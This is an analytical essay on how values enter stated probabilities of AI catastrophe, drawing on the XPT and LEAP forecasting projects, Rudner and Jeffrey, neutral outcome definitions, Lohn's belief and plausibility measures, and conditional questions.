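# Separating probabilities from values in AI forecasts: elicitation methods and their results

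## How values get into a stated probability

Researchers, company heads and survey respondents usually give percentages for how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster, and other people use these figures to decide how seriously to take the danger. Many of the best-known figures are for loosely worded outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke in 2023 of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans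 at every task.

Words like "bad" and "catastrophic" partly express value judgments, so a probability given for an outcome described that way may reflect more than what the person expects to happen. A person's *credence* is the probability they actually assign to an event. Their *reported probability* is the number they state, which may differ from their credence. Their *valuation* is how good or bad they consider the outcome, regardless of how likely it is. Elicitation methods, which are procedures for getting a number from a person, try to measure credence separately from valuation.

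### The arithmetic of acting on a forecast

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent an outcome that someone rates as a loss of L in the same unit. If their credence in the outcome is p, the expected loss without the precaution is p × L. The precaution is worth taking if p × L exceeds C, or equivalently if p exceeds C/L. The threshold C/L depends on what the person values, while p should depend only on what they expect to happen.

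Suppose C is 1 and Smith and Jones both hold p = 2%. Smith rates the loss at 100, so his threshold is 1%, his expected loss is 2, and he buys. Jones rates it at 20, so his threshold is 5%, his expected loss is 0.4, and he declines. Neither has made a mistake, since they agree on the probability and differ only in how they rate the loss. New evidence could bring them to the same choice by pushing p above 5% or below 1%.

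Suppose Smith believes the probability is 2% but tells Jones it is 6% because the stakes are high. Jones multiplies 6% by his own loss of 20, gets 1.2, and buys a precaution that he would have declined at 2%. Smith's values have affected Jones's decision through a number that Jones took as a factual estimate. If Smith also uses the 6% in his own decision, he counts the same loss twice, once in p and once in L.

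### Rudner, Jeffrey and the scientist's number

The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science, and not just as citizens. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, he reasoned, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that its probability is high enough, and how high is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This is the same threshold, C/L, with accepting the hypothesis in place of taking the precaution.

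In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) granted the reasoning but rejected the premise that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a physician is deciding whether to inoculate a child with a batch of polio vaccine, and a veterinarian is deciding whether to give it to a monkey. No single verdict on whether the batch is free of active virus serves both, because the consequences of a mistake differ. The scientist can give them the same probability and let each apply their own utilities. Probabilistic forecasting of AI risk relies on the same division of labour, in which the forecaster supplies p and the decision-maker supplies L and C.

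Jeffrey also showed how easily an argument can slide from probability to utility. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates first argues that inquiry is likely to yield knowledge. He then concedes that he may be wrong, but says that we are better off inquiring anyway. As Jeffrey reconstructed it, this second reply concerns utility. If knowledge is worth 1,000 on some scale where wasted effort is small, inquiry is rational even at a probability of .001. Similarly, an argument for precautions against AI can claim that harm is likely, or that it would be bad enough to justify precautions even if it is unlikely. A listener who doesn't notice a switch from the first claim to the second will mistake a claim about how bad the harm would be for evidence that it is likely.

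Rudner had replied to the probability-only answer three years before Jeffrey published it. He argued that settling on the statement that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that p is the right figure, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about degrees of confidence any more than they should accept other hypotheses. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. The dispute is not fully settled. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* recounts the philosopher Heather Douglas's view that Jeffrey's answer starts a regress of probabilities assigned to probabilities, but expresses doubt that the regress is vicious.

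In forecasting, the distinction between credence and report weakens Rudner's objection. Being 2% confident is not obviously an act of acceptance, but writing "2%" is an act, and a forecaster could choose between 2% and 3% by asking which error would do more harm. An organiser can partly remedy this by paying all forecasters by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which stating one's credence maximises the expected reward. The penalty for a wrong number then no longer depends on each forecaster's private view of the stakes.

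Another of Douglas's arguments is harder to answer because it concerns the evidence rather than the final number. Pathologists examine tissue from laboratory rats to learn whether dioxins cause liver cancer, and some samples are borderline. A pathologist who fears under-regulation will tend to call them malignant, while one who fears over-regulation will tend to call them harmless. These choices affect any probability that a statistician later computes from the counts, however honest the computation. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* proposes classifying every borderline sample one way, then every one the other way, and reporting the two results as bounds. That works where someone can list the doubtful cases, but a forecaster weighing arguments about AI systems that nobody has built yet has no comparable set of cases to reclassify.

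### Two projects that supply most of the evidence

Much of what is known about how forecasters of AI risk behave comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The institute develops forecasting methods and assembles panels of experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments).

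The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reverses the two counts, but her results table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the total cannot be 80. Participants refined their forecasts and written rationales with a team over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for good rationales. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts, because the events were too far away to wait for.

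The XPT defined its outcomes by counting people. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the results, probably nothing in recorded history counts as a catastrophe by this definition, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

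The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction caused by AI by the same date, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The expert medians come from only about 30 people. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the disagreement in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants tried to find its sources.

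The XPT also shows that a person's spending preferences reveal little about their credence. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, Hadshar reports, although their extinction forecasts differed by a factor of eight. The arithmetic above allows this. If two people both rate the loss at more than about 263 times the cost of a precaution, the threshold C/L is below 0.38%, and both will take the precaution even if one forecasts 0.38% and the other 3%. Real budgets also depend on other factors, such as how much money a problem already receives. When asked how to split $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, superforecasters in the closing survey put nuclear risk ahead of AI.

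The institute's other large project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025 and became public that November. At launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer alongside them. Unlike the XPT, which was a single tournament about rare disasters, LEAP will survey the same panel until 2028. Its early waves asked mainly about things that will be measured within a few years, such as the share of American working hours that generative AI assists or the share of the country's electricity that AI consumes. Panelists also explain their answers in writing.

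One early LEAP result was a predicted vote share that was first reported as a probability. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. Experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, since a person can be certain that 23% of a panel will vote a certain way. The institute changed the wording after readers objected.

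### Three routes

Values can change which question a person thinks they are answering, what they believe, or what probability they state.

Values enter most visibly through the meaning of the question. Two respondents might both see a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a separate 10% chance that it leaves most people alive, comfortable and permanently without political power. If a survey asks for the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, the respondent who counts the loss of power as extremely bad will answer 11%, and the one who doesn't will answer 1%. An analyst who sees only the answers will record an elevenfold disagreement about the future, even though the forecasts are identical. The same problem can remain when the outcome is carefully defined. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%, far above either XPT group's figure for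 extinction. But he was forecasting the destruction of "humanity's long-term potential", which Hadshar notes is strictly broader than extinction, and which also requires a view about what potential is worth having. Part of the difference between his 10% and the XPT's 0.38% therefore comes from forecasting different outcomes, but nobody can tell how large that part is from the numbers alone.

Values can also affect the probability a forecaster reports, even when the question is clear and the forecaster's credence is sound. A campaigner may round up to get attention, and an employee of an AI company may round down to avoid alarming customers. Payment can also skew reports without any intent to persuade, since nobody can collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction. *The Extinction Tournament* mostly dismisses this last worry for the XPT, arguing that most of the money rewarded other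 things and that the gap between 3% and 0.4% was too small to be worth gaming. Those are decent answers to the worry about money, but they are less relevant to loyalty. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant wondered whether strong team identities had fostered "tribal stubbornness" among both experts and superforecasters.

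A stated probability can also differ from a forecaster's private impression for a good reason, such as deference to other forecasters. *The Extinction Tournament* lowers its estimate of the chance of AI extinction from 33% to 20–25% in response to the XPT results, although its author's own impression of the arguments remained higher. Anyone who collects the lower figure gets a mix of his judgment and his deference to people whose forecasts may already be in the sample.

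Values are hardest to detect when they shape the credence itself. A person who dreads extinction may read more about it and stop checking once they reach a number that feels safe. A person who would hate to see a useful technology held back may be just as selective in the other direction. Both then honestly report what they believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This correlation could arise because the arguments persuade people who encounter them, or because worried people seek them out.

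Karger and colleagues suggest that XPT participants were stubborn because they looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they faced no embarrassing correction. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This gives some reason to suspect that values distorted the probabilities, but it doesn't show that they did. People also protect opinions that have no moral weight for them, and two groups who expect the same AI progress by 2030 may disagree about 2100 for purely empirical reasons.

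The methods for separating probability from value differ in which of these points they try to repair.

| Method | Main target |
|---|---|
| Neutral outcome definitions, which use observable quantities only | Meaning of the question |
| Conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?") | Meaning of the question; they also locate differences in credence |
| Proper scoring rules | Report |
| Reciprocal scoring | Report, where the event comes too late to score |
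| Blinding (hiding who forecasts, who argues or who judges) | Report and credence |
| Adversarial collaboration | Credence |
| Risk models with separate entries for probability and loss | Meaning of the question |

An elicitation method helps little if it doesn't address the way values entered the stated probability. For example, paying for accuracy doesn't correct the answer of a respondent who has honestly answered a different question, and a neutral definition doesn't stop a campaigner from rounding the probability up.

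### Signs that a method has worked

Nobody can observe a credence directly, so researchers have to judge these methods by their effects. Four effects would count in a method's favour: answers stay the same when the question is reworded, opposed camps disagree less once the value-laden part of the question is removed, credences don't correlate with separately measured values, and forecasts turn out to be accurate. Each of these can also appear, or fail to appear, for reasons unrelated to values.

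If a probability expresses an expectation about an event, it should stay the same when the event is described differently. In the XPT's survey of the public, however, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, as commenters noted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The switch did not change anyone's values, so the more likely cause is the difficulty of thinking about very small numbers. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the tournament's participants would have moved less than the public. A commenter replied that an effect could be much smaller than a factor of a million and still be enormous, and neither could point to the same test on experts. A stable estimate can still reflect values, since a campaigner who has settled on 20% will say 20% in any format.

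If two groups differ only in what they call bad, the gap between their forecasts should shrink under a neutral definition, but whether it has shrunk depends on how it is measured. Between catastrophe and extinction, the gap between XPT experts and superforecasters falls from 9.87 percentage points to 2.62, but as a ratio it grows from 5.6 to 7.9. Any switch to a rarer event pushes both groups' probabilities towards zero, which narrows the gap in percentage points whatever their values. Groups may also converge out of politeness or fatigue. If the gap persists under a neutral definition, as it did in the XPT, wording was not the only cause. The remaining gap could reflect honest disagreement about the facts or the influence of values on the probabilities themselves.

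One way to test whether values affect forecasts is to ask people how bad they think various outcomes would be and check whether their answers predict their forecasts. A correlation would be hard to interpret. About 42% of XPT experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement work on extinction risk. Concern for the far future may have raised those experts' estimates directly, or it may equally have led them to study the subject, and what they learned may have raised their estimates. A lack of correlation would also be hard to interpret, because people who volunteer for months of forecasting about extinction probably all care about it, which would leave too little variation to reveal a relationship. Another approach is to examine the reasons people give. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI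 risk from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that the disagreements were mainly causal and predictive rather than moral. However, the paper cautions that the reasoning people express may not match the private reasoning behind their opinions. A transcript also would not show how someone's values influence what they pay attention to.

Forecasts of existential risk can be checked against outcomes only after a very long wait. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives this as one of several reasons why forecasting tournaments are misaligned with the goal of useful forecasts in this field. Even after the wait, the outcome would be weak evidence about which forecast was better. If humanity reaches 2100 without extinction by AI, a forecaster who put the risk at 3% will have given that outcome a probability of 97%, and one who put it at 0.38% will have given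 it 99.62%. Someone who began undecided between the two forecasts should end up only 50.7% in favour of the lower one.

Short-run questions can be scored, but the results so far help little in judging long-run forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, giving the actual outcomes on four measures average probabilities of 9.7% and 24.6% respectively. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. Accuracy also doesn't show that forecasters reported their beliefs honestly, since anyone who exaggerated the pace of AI in 2022 to attract attention would have done fairly well on those four measures.

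## Defining outcomes without value words

A neutral outcome definition describes an event in observable quantities, so forecasters don't each have to decide what counts as "bad" or "doom" before giving a probability.

### From a loaded word to a countable event

To replace the question "Will AI lead to doom?", an organiser first needs a quantity, such as the number of people alive or the output of the world economy. The quantity needs a threshold, and often a duration, because a population that falls below some level for a year may recover. The question also needs a date, a rule for deciding whether AI caused the event, and a judge for cases the rules leave open.

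The XPT's two definitions counted only people (over 10% dead within five years, or fewer than 5,000 left). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 adversarial collaboration, also included a collapse with survivors. It defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population stays below 1 million, for at least a million years beginning before 2100.

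These definitions classify some futures differently, even if AI is plainly the cause in all of them.

| Event | XPT catastrophe | XPT extinction | 2023 existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two billion people die within three years, and the population then recovers | Yes | No | No |
| The population falls to 4,000 within a year and recovers over 10,000 years | Yes | Yes | No |
| The population falls to 500,000 within a year and stays there for a million years | Yes | No | Yes |
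| Everyone lives comfortably under AI systems that nobody can remove from power | No | No | No |

Changing the threshold can greatly change the size of a disagreement. At the end of the 2023 project, the median forecast of existential catastrophe was 20% among concerned participants and 0.12% among sceptics. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between the medians fell from about 170 to 32, but the gap grew from 20 percentage points to 31. The two groups therefore disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

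The rule for causation matters as much as the threshold. In the 2023 project, AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. The panel would consist of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, half working on global health and well-being and half on long-run risks to humanity.

This rule attributes a wide range of disasters to AI. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, said it would probably cover a virus that bad actors designed with AI, or a nuclear war that began because AI had shifted the balance of power. Blake found it hard to think of any disaster of that size this century, short of an asteroid strike, that wouldn't involve AI in some major way. A forecaster who had only rogue AI systems in mind would be answering a much narrower question. The rule is also strict about how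 much of the panel must agree, so a catastrophe that 75% of the panel blamed on AI would not count. No panel would exist after an extinction, so forecasters have to imagine its verdict.

Even a definition this detailed can contain value judgments. The 2023 rules define a human using tests of ancestry and interbreeding, but they don't count it as a catastrophe if all humans *chose* to become digital entities. Biological humans would be just as absent if they had been forced, so the exception depends on consent, and two judges could disagree about how much economic or social pressure is compatible with a free choice.

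Participants also had to work out what the numbers in the definition implied, and one sceptic changed their forecast twice as they came to understand the question better. They started at 0.1%, having concentrated on the million-year requirement. They rose to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that the definition would include a disaster before 2100 that made extinction nearly certain a century later. They then came down to 0.2%, partly because they realised that the economic threshold meant a fall in output of more than 99% and the death of perhaps 85% of the population.

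### One person's view, several numbers

Lists of famous people's estimates usually ignore differences in how the outcome is defined. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) listed estimates from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the view that AI is likely to kill everyone. The forecaster Eli Lifland was at 35%, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 10–20%. The list does note that Holden Karnofsky's 50% answers "a somewhat related question".

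Christiano explained his own view in more detail that year in a post called *My views on "doom"*. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his figures. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points from systems that humans build and 7 from smarter systems that AI builds later. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI arriving at 20%, with 11 points from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He put the probability that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years at 46%, the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass deaths, and 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

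So Christiano has at least three answers to "What is your probability of doom?", and he didn't change his mind between them. On the Astral Codex Ten list, 20% would put him below Lifland, who is at 35%, and 46% would put him above. But nobody can tell whether Lifland's 35% is comparable to either number without knowing what he was forecasting.

The breakdown is more useful than any of the three totals, because readers can add up the parts that matter to them. If 11 of the 22 points for takeover come with mass death, someone who cares only about mass death adds those 11 to the 9 points for mass death without takeover and gets 20%. Someone who also fears losing control to AI adds the other 11 points for takeover and gets 31%, and someone who counts permanent dystopia too gets 46%. These sums are approximate, because the later takeovers may fall outside the ten-year window. All three readers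 can accept Christiano's probabilities while disagreeing with him and with each other about which outcomes would be terrible.

That works for the parts that describe events, but the phrase "irreversibly messed up" still depends on values. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* argued that a future can be neither good nor irreversibly bad. In the commenter's example, AI lets one immortal dictator hold all political power. Things are clearly not going well, the commenter wrote, but whether they are bad forever depends on the psychology of one person. The 15% therefore includes some judgment about which futures are beyond repair, and readers who judge differently can't subtract it.

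AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, has asked one question about an "extremely bad" outcome and another about extinction or disempowerment. The second wording is better because it names an outcome other than extinction that many worried researchers have in mind, but it doesn't specify how much power humanity would have to lose. It also combines the two outcomes, so two respondents who both answer 10% might be forecasting almost entirely different things, one death and the other a loss of control, and their answers wouldn't show which one each person meant.

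### Did the wording hide agreement?

A survey within the 2023 project provides the best evidence on what happens when organisers replace one headline outcome with many. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the probability of each of ten mutually exclusive outcomes by 2100, plus "other", assuming that nothing except AI caused extinction first. They measured well-being by the median country's 0-to-10 life-evaluation score in the World Happiness Report, and counted a score below 4 as a bad outcome. The median country for 2020–2022 was Bolivia, with 5.684.

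| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Humans use AI to cause extinction on purpose, by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally, by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction that nobody intended, by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction, by 2100 | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through human misuse of AI, by 2100 | 2% | 4% |
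| Well-being below 4, mainly without human intent, by 2100 | 1% | 2.5% |
| At least one of the above before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| At least one between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| At least one between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives each group's probability of at least one bad outcome within a thousand years, which is 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The same two groups' unrounded forecasts of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 had differed by a factor of 800.

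The two groups may have agreed all along that AI is dangerous, but a narrow question about extinction by 2100 hid their agreement. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* leans towards this reading, saying that even some sceptics see "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". Alternatively, the question with a longer timeframe and a wider range of outcomes may measure something else, on which the two groups happen to give similar numbers.

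The survey changed the extinction question by widening the list of outcomes and extending the period. With the wider list but the date still at 2100, one group's forecast was 35% and the other's was 7.6%. The ratio is much smaller than for extinction, but the gap of 27 percentage points is larger than the 20-point gap on existential catastrophe. If the groups had disagreed only about whether extinction was the right thing to worry about, their forecasts for the wider list should have been close.

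The two totals also consist of different events. Among the sceptics, the medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 0.06%, population collapse adds 1%, and the two kinds of low well-being add 6.5%. The sum is almost exactly their 7.6% total, and low well-being makes up about six-sevenths of it. Among the concerned, the medians add up to only 23.5%, compared with their 35% total, because medians of separate answers needn't sum to the median of the total. Extinction makes up about two-thirds of that 23.5%. So a typical sceptic who worries about AI this century is mainly worried about something like a surveillance state, while a typical concerned participant is mainly worried that everyone will die. Calling both outcomes "catastrophe" brings back the ambiguity that the survey had removed.

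Extending the period narrows the gap further, but it would do so for many pairs of forecasters who agree about very little. A constant risk of 0.036% a year adds up to 30% over a thousand years but less than 3% by 2100, so anyone who thinks that human institutions tend to fail eventually could arrive at 30% without any particular view about AI. The survey also didn't ask which of the bad outcomes people expected after 2100, when most of the sceptics' probability falls. Even over a thousand years the groups still differed, since the sceptics' median of 70% for none of these outcomes was higher than about three-quarters of the concerned forecasts.

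These results come from 22 people, and some answers are missing. The researchers discarded one sceptic's answers to four questions because of a mistake in the wording. Participants also stressed that they had little confidence in forecasts over such periods, and people with little evidence may well settle on similar moderate numbers.

The second reading therefore seems mostly right. The groups disagreed about whether AI will kill everyone this century, and careful wording did not remove that disagreement. But the first reading is right that "sceptic" was a misleading name for people who gave AI a 7.6% chance of a terrible outcome by 2100. Several of them described their own forecasts as worryingly high. Blake thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, since both were "too damn high". Blake's threshold for action, C/L, was therefore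 below 1%.

A more direct test would be to ask the same people for the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome by 2100, then for the probabilities of a list of specific events, and then which of those events they had counted as extremely bad. If the groups disagreed on the "extremely bad" question but agreed on every event, the wording would explain their disagreement. The 2023 survey didn't include the "extremely bad" question, so it can't show whether wording causes such disagreement.

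### What a neutral definition leaves out

Neutral definitions can exclude what people fear, or include outcomes that some of them don't mind. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 in the sceptical group, where three of the 11 participants answered "never". The question contains no value words, and some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard such a displacement as bad. Someone who expects it by 2045 might therefore be forecasting a disaster or a good outcome for humans.

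The opposite problem arose when a concerned participant lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%. They had come to give more weight to futures in which AI takes over but doesn't immediately drive humans extinct, perhaps because it keeps some of them alive to trade with distant aliens. They tentatively gave such futures 10%. They hadn't become any more confident that humans would stay in charge, but anyone who tracked only the headline number would have recorded the drop as good news.

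An organiser can add the missing outcome to the list, but then has to say what distinguishes a bad takeover from a harmless one, which requires a value judgment. Joe Carlsmith, for example, puts that judgment in a separate final premise of his risk model, about whether disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

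Thresholds involve the same kind of choice. The facts don't determine that the death of 10% of humanity is a catastrophe and the death of 9% is something less, or that misery begins at 4 out of 10. Some choices are easy to miss, such as using a well-being score for the median *country*, which gives Malta the same weight as India. A few very populous countries could become wretched without changing that score much. Someone who thinks every person should count equally would pick another measure and might report a different probability.

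A loaded question leaves each respondent to make a value judgment privately. With a neutral definition, the organiser makes that judgment in public, and everybody answers the same question. A critic who dislikes the 10% threshold can ask for forecasts at 1% and 50% as well. Readers may still forget that the organiser made a choice, and treat a low probability of the defined event as a low probability of any outcome they would consider bad.

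### The form of the answer

Even when an event is clearly defined, respondents have to turn a vague sense of "very unlikely" into a number, and the answer format can affect which number they choose. In a survey for the XPT, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude, equivalent to going from 1% to one in 100 million, when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages.

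The way people use percentages may explain the difference. Someone who wants to say "hardly any chance, but not none" will often write 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero. With odds, "one in a million" is just as easy to write. But the odds version also showed respondents the odds of familiar rare events. That comparison may have lowered answers by itself, because an extinction forecast of one in 100 looks absurdly high beside the chance of a freak accident that kills a few people a year. Since the format and the comparison changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show which version comes closer to what people believe. Perhaps most respondents had no belief precise enough to distinguish one in 100 from one in a million.

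Practised forecasters are better at this, but the records of the 2023 project show similar problems. One sceptic forecast 0.2%, then answered a series of questions that split the risk into steps and got about a hundredth of that. They explained that they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0% and were reluctant to use so many digits. They then halved their forecast to 0.1%, although a hundredfold cut would have meant 0.002%. Another described arguing endlessly with themselves about how many zeroes to put after the decimal point, and said they had removed one with very little logic. A third corrected an entry, explaining that they had mistyped one in a million as one in ten million. The published table gives the mistaken entry as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion, so somebody probably also confused a decimal fraction with a percentage.

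Such errors hardly affect a group whose forecasts lie around 20%, but they have a large effect on any ratio with a tiny denominator. At the start of the project, the two groups' medians were 25% and 0.1%, which differ by a factor of 250. Their means were 28.4% and 0.54%, which differ by a factor of 53. The gap in percentage points was about 25 for the medians and 28 for the means. A claim that the two camps are "250 times" apart therefore depends heavily on how the sceptics handled small numbers, unlike a claim that they are about 25 points apart.

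### Belief and plausibility in place of one number

Some critics object to asking for a single number, however carefully the question is worded. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability does not distinguish randomness from ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance.

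Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. The evidence supports a star on 1/6 of the sides, which Lohn calls the *belief*. As many as 4/6 of the sides might have a star, because only two are known to be blank, and this is the *plausibility*. If you had to give a single probability, you could go by the sides you have seen and answer 1/3. If you had seen all six sides, the three numbers would be the same.

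For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide a total of 1 among certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 has a probability of 25%, and so does an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't distinguish the first expert, who claims to know a great deal, from the second, who has almost no evidence in either direction and considers catastrophe 99.7% plausible.

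Lohn applies this to the two groups of 2023. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995, and the concerned group's 25% from C = 0.0005 and N = 0.0015. Both groups would then see equally strong evidence for catastrophe, and would differ only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants about this, so the example shows only what is mathematically possible. Lohn expects that the groups' beliefs did differ, given their arguments. He recommends continuing to ask for the probability, and also asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

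The extra questions seem worth asking, but the numbers they produce depend on how analysts treat ignorance and combine experts' answers. Lohn's formula for probability leaves out ignorance. The expert with I = 0.996 could just as reasonably split that ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, and would then report 49.9% instead of 25%. Lohn also considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's total is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility, and another gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn concedes that these varied results are an important shortcoming, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

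The main argument for a single number is that people have to act. If someone would buy a precaution at any probability above 1%, and the belief in catastrophe is 0.1% and the plausibility 99.7%, the threshold lies between the two and they need another rule to decide. A cautious person will use the plausibility and someone who resents the cost will use the belief, so their values affect the decision a second time, in addition to their effect through C/L. A single credence avoids this, and an organiser can later score it against what happened, using rules that forecasters and researchers already understand.

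Defenders of Lohn's approach could fairly reply that a 25% credence based on almost no evidence only looks more definite, and that a decision-maker who knew how little evidence there was might fund research before funding the precaution. That is a good reason to collect the extra answers alongside the probability. But the outcome still needs a clear definition, because Lohn sets aside the question of how much destruction counts as catastrophic, and two experts who disagree about that will also disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe. Lohn says nobody has yet applied belief and plausibility to AI risk.

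## Conditional questions: finding where forecasts part

Two people can give very different probabilities for the same well-defined event without knowing what they disagree about. A conditional question asks how likely the event is if something else happens first. An organiser can use the answers to a few such questions to break each forecast into parts and see which parts differ.

### Breaking up a forecast

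Let U be the disputed outcome and C an event that would come earlier. Any consistent forecast of U satisfies

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

where P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens, and P(U|not C) is its probability if C doesn't happen.

Suppose U is an AI catastrophe by 2100, under a neutral definition, and C is AI doing nearly all office work by 2035. Three people might forecast as follows.

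| Forecaster | P(C) | Probability of U if C happens | Probability of U if C doesn't happen | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 80% | 10% | 1% | 8.2% |
| Jones | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Brown | 80% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Smith and Jones disagree only about how fast AI will improve. If Jones adopted Smith's 80%, his total would also be 8.2%, and once 2035 is over they will agree whatever has happened. Smith and Brown expect the same progress but draw different conclusions from it. If AI does take over office work, their forecasts will differ more than they do now. Jones and Brown have similar totals for unrelated reasons, and a survey that collected only P(U) would group them together.

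Forecasters can fill in this table without judging whether any outcome is good or bad. Smith may dread AI doing office work and Jones may look forward to it, but both can say how likely it is, and how likely a catastrophe would be afterwards. Dread or hope could still bias their answers, but conditional questions narrow down where to look for that bias. If Smith's values explain why his forecast differs from Jones's, they must have affected his P(C).

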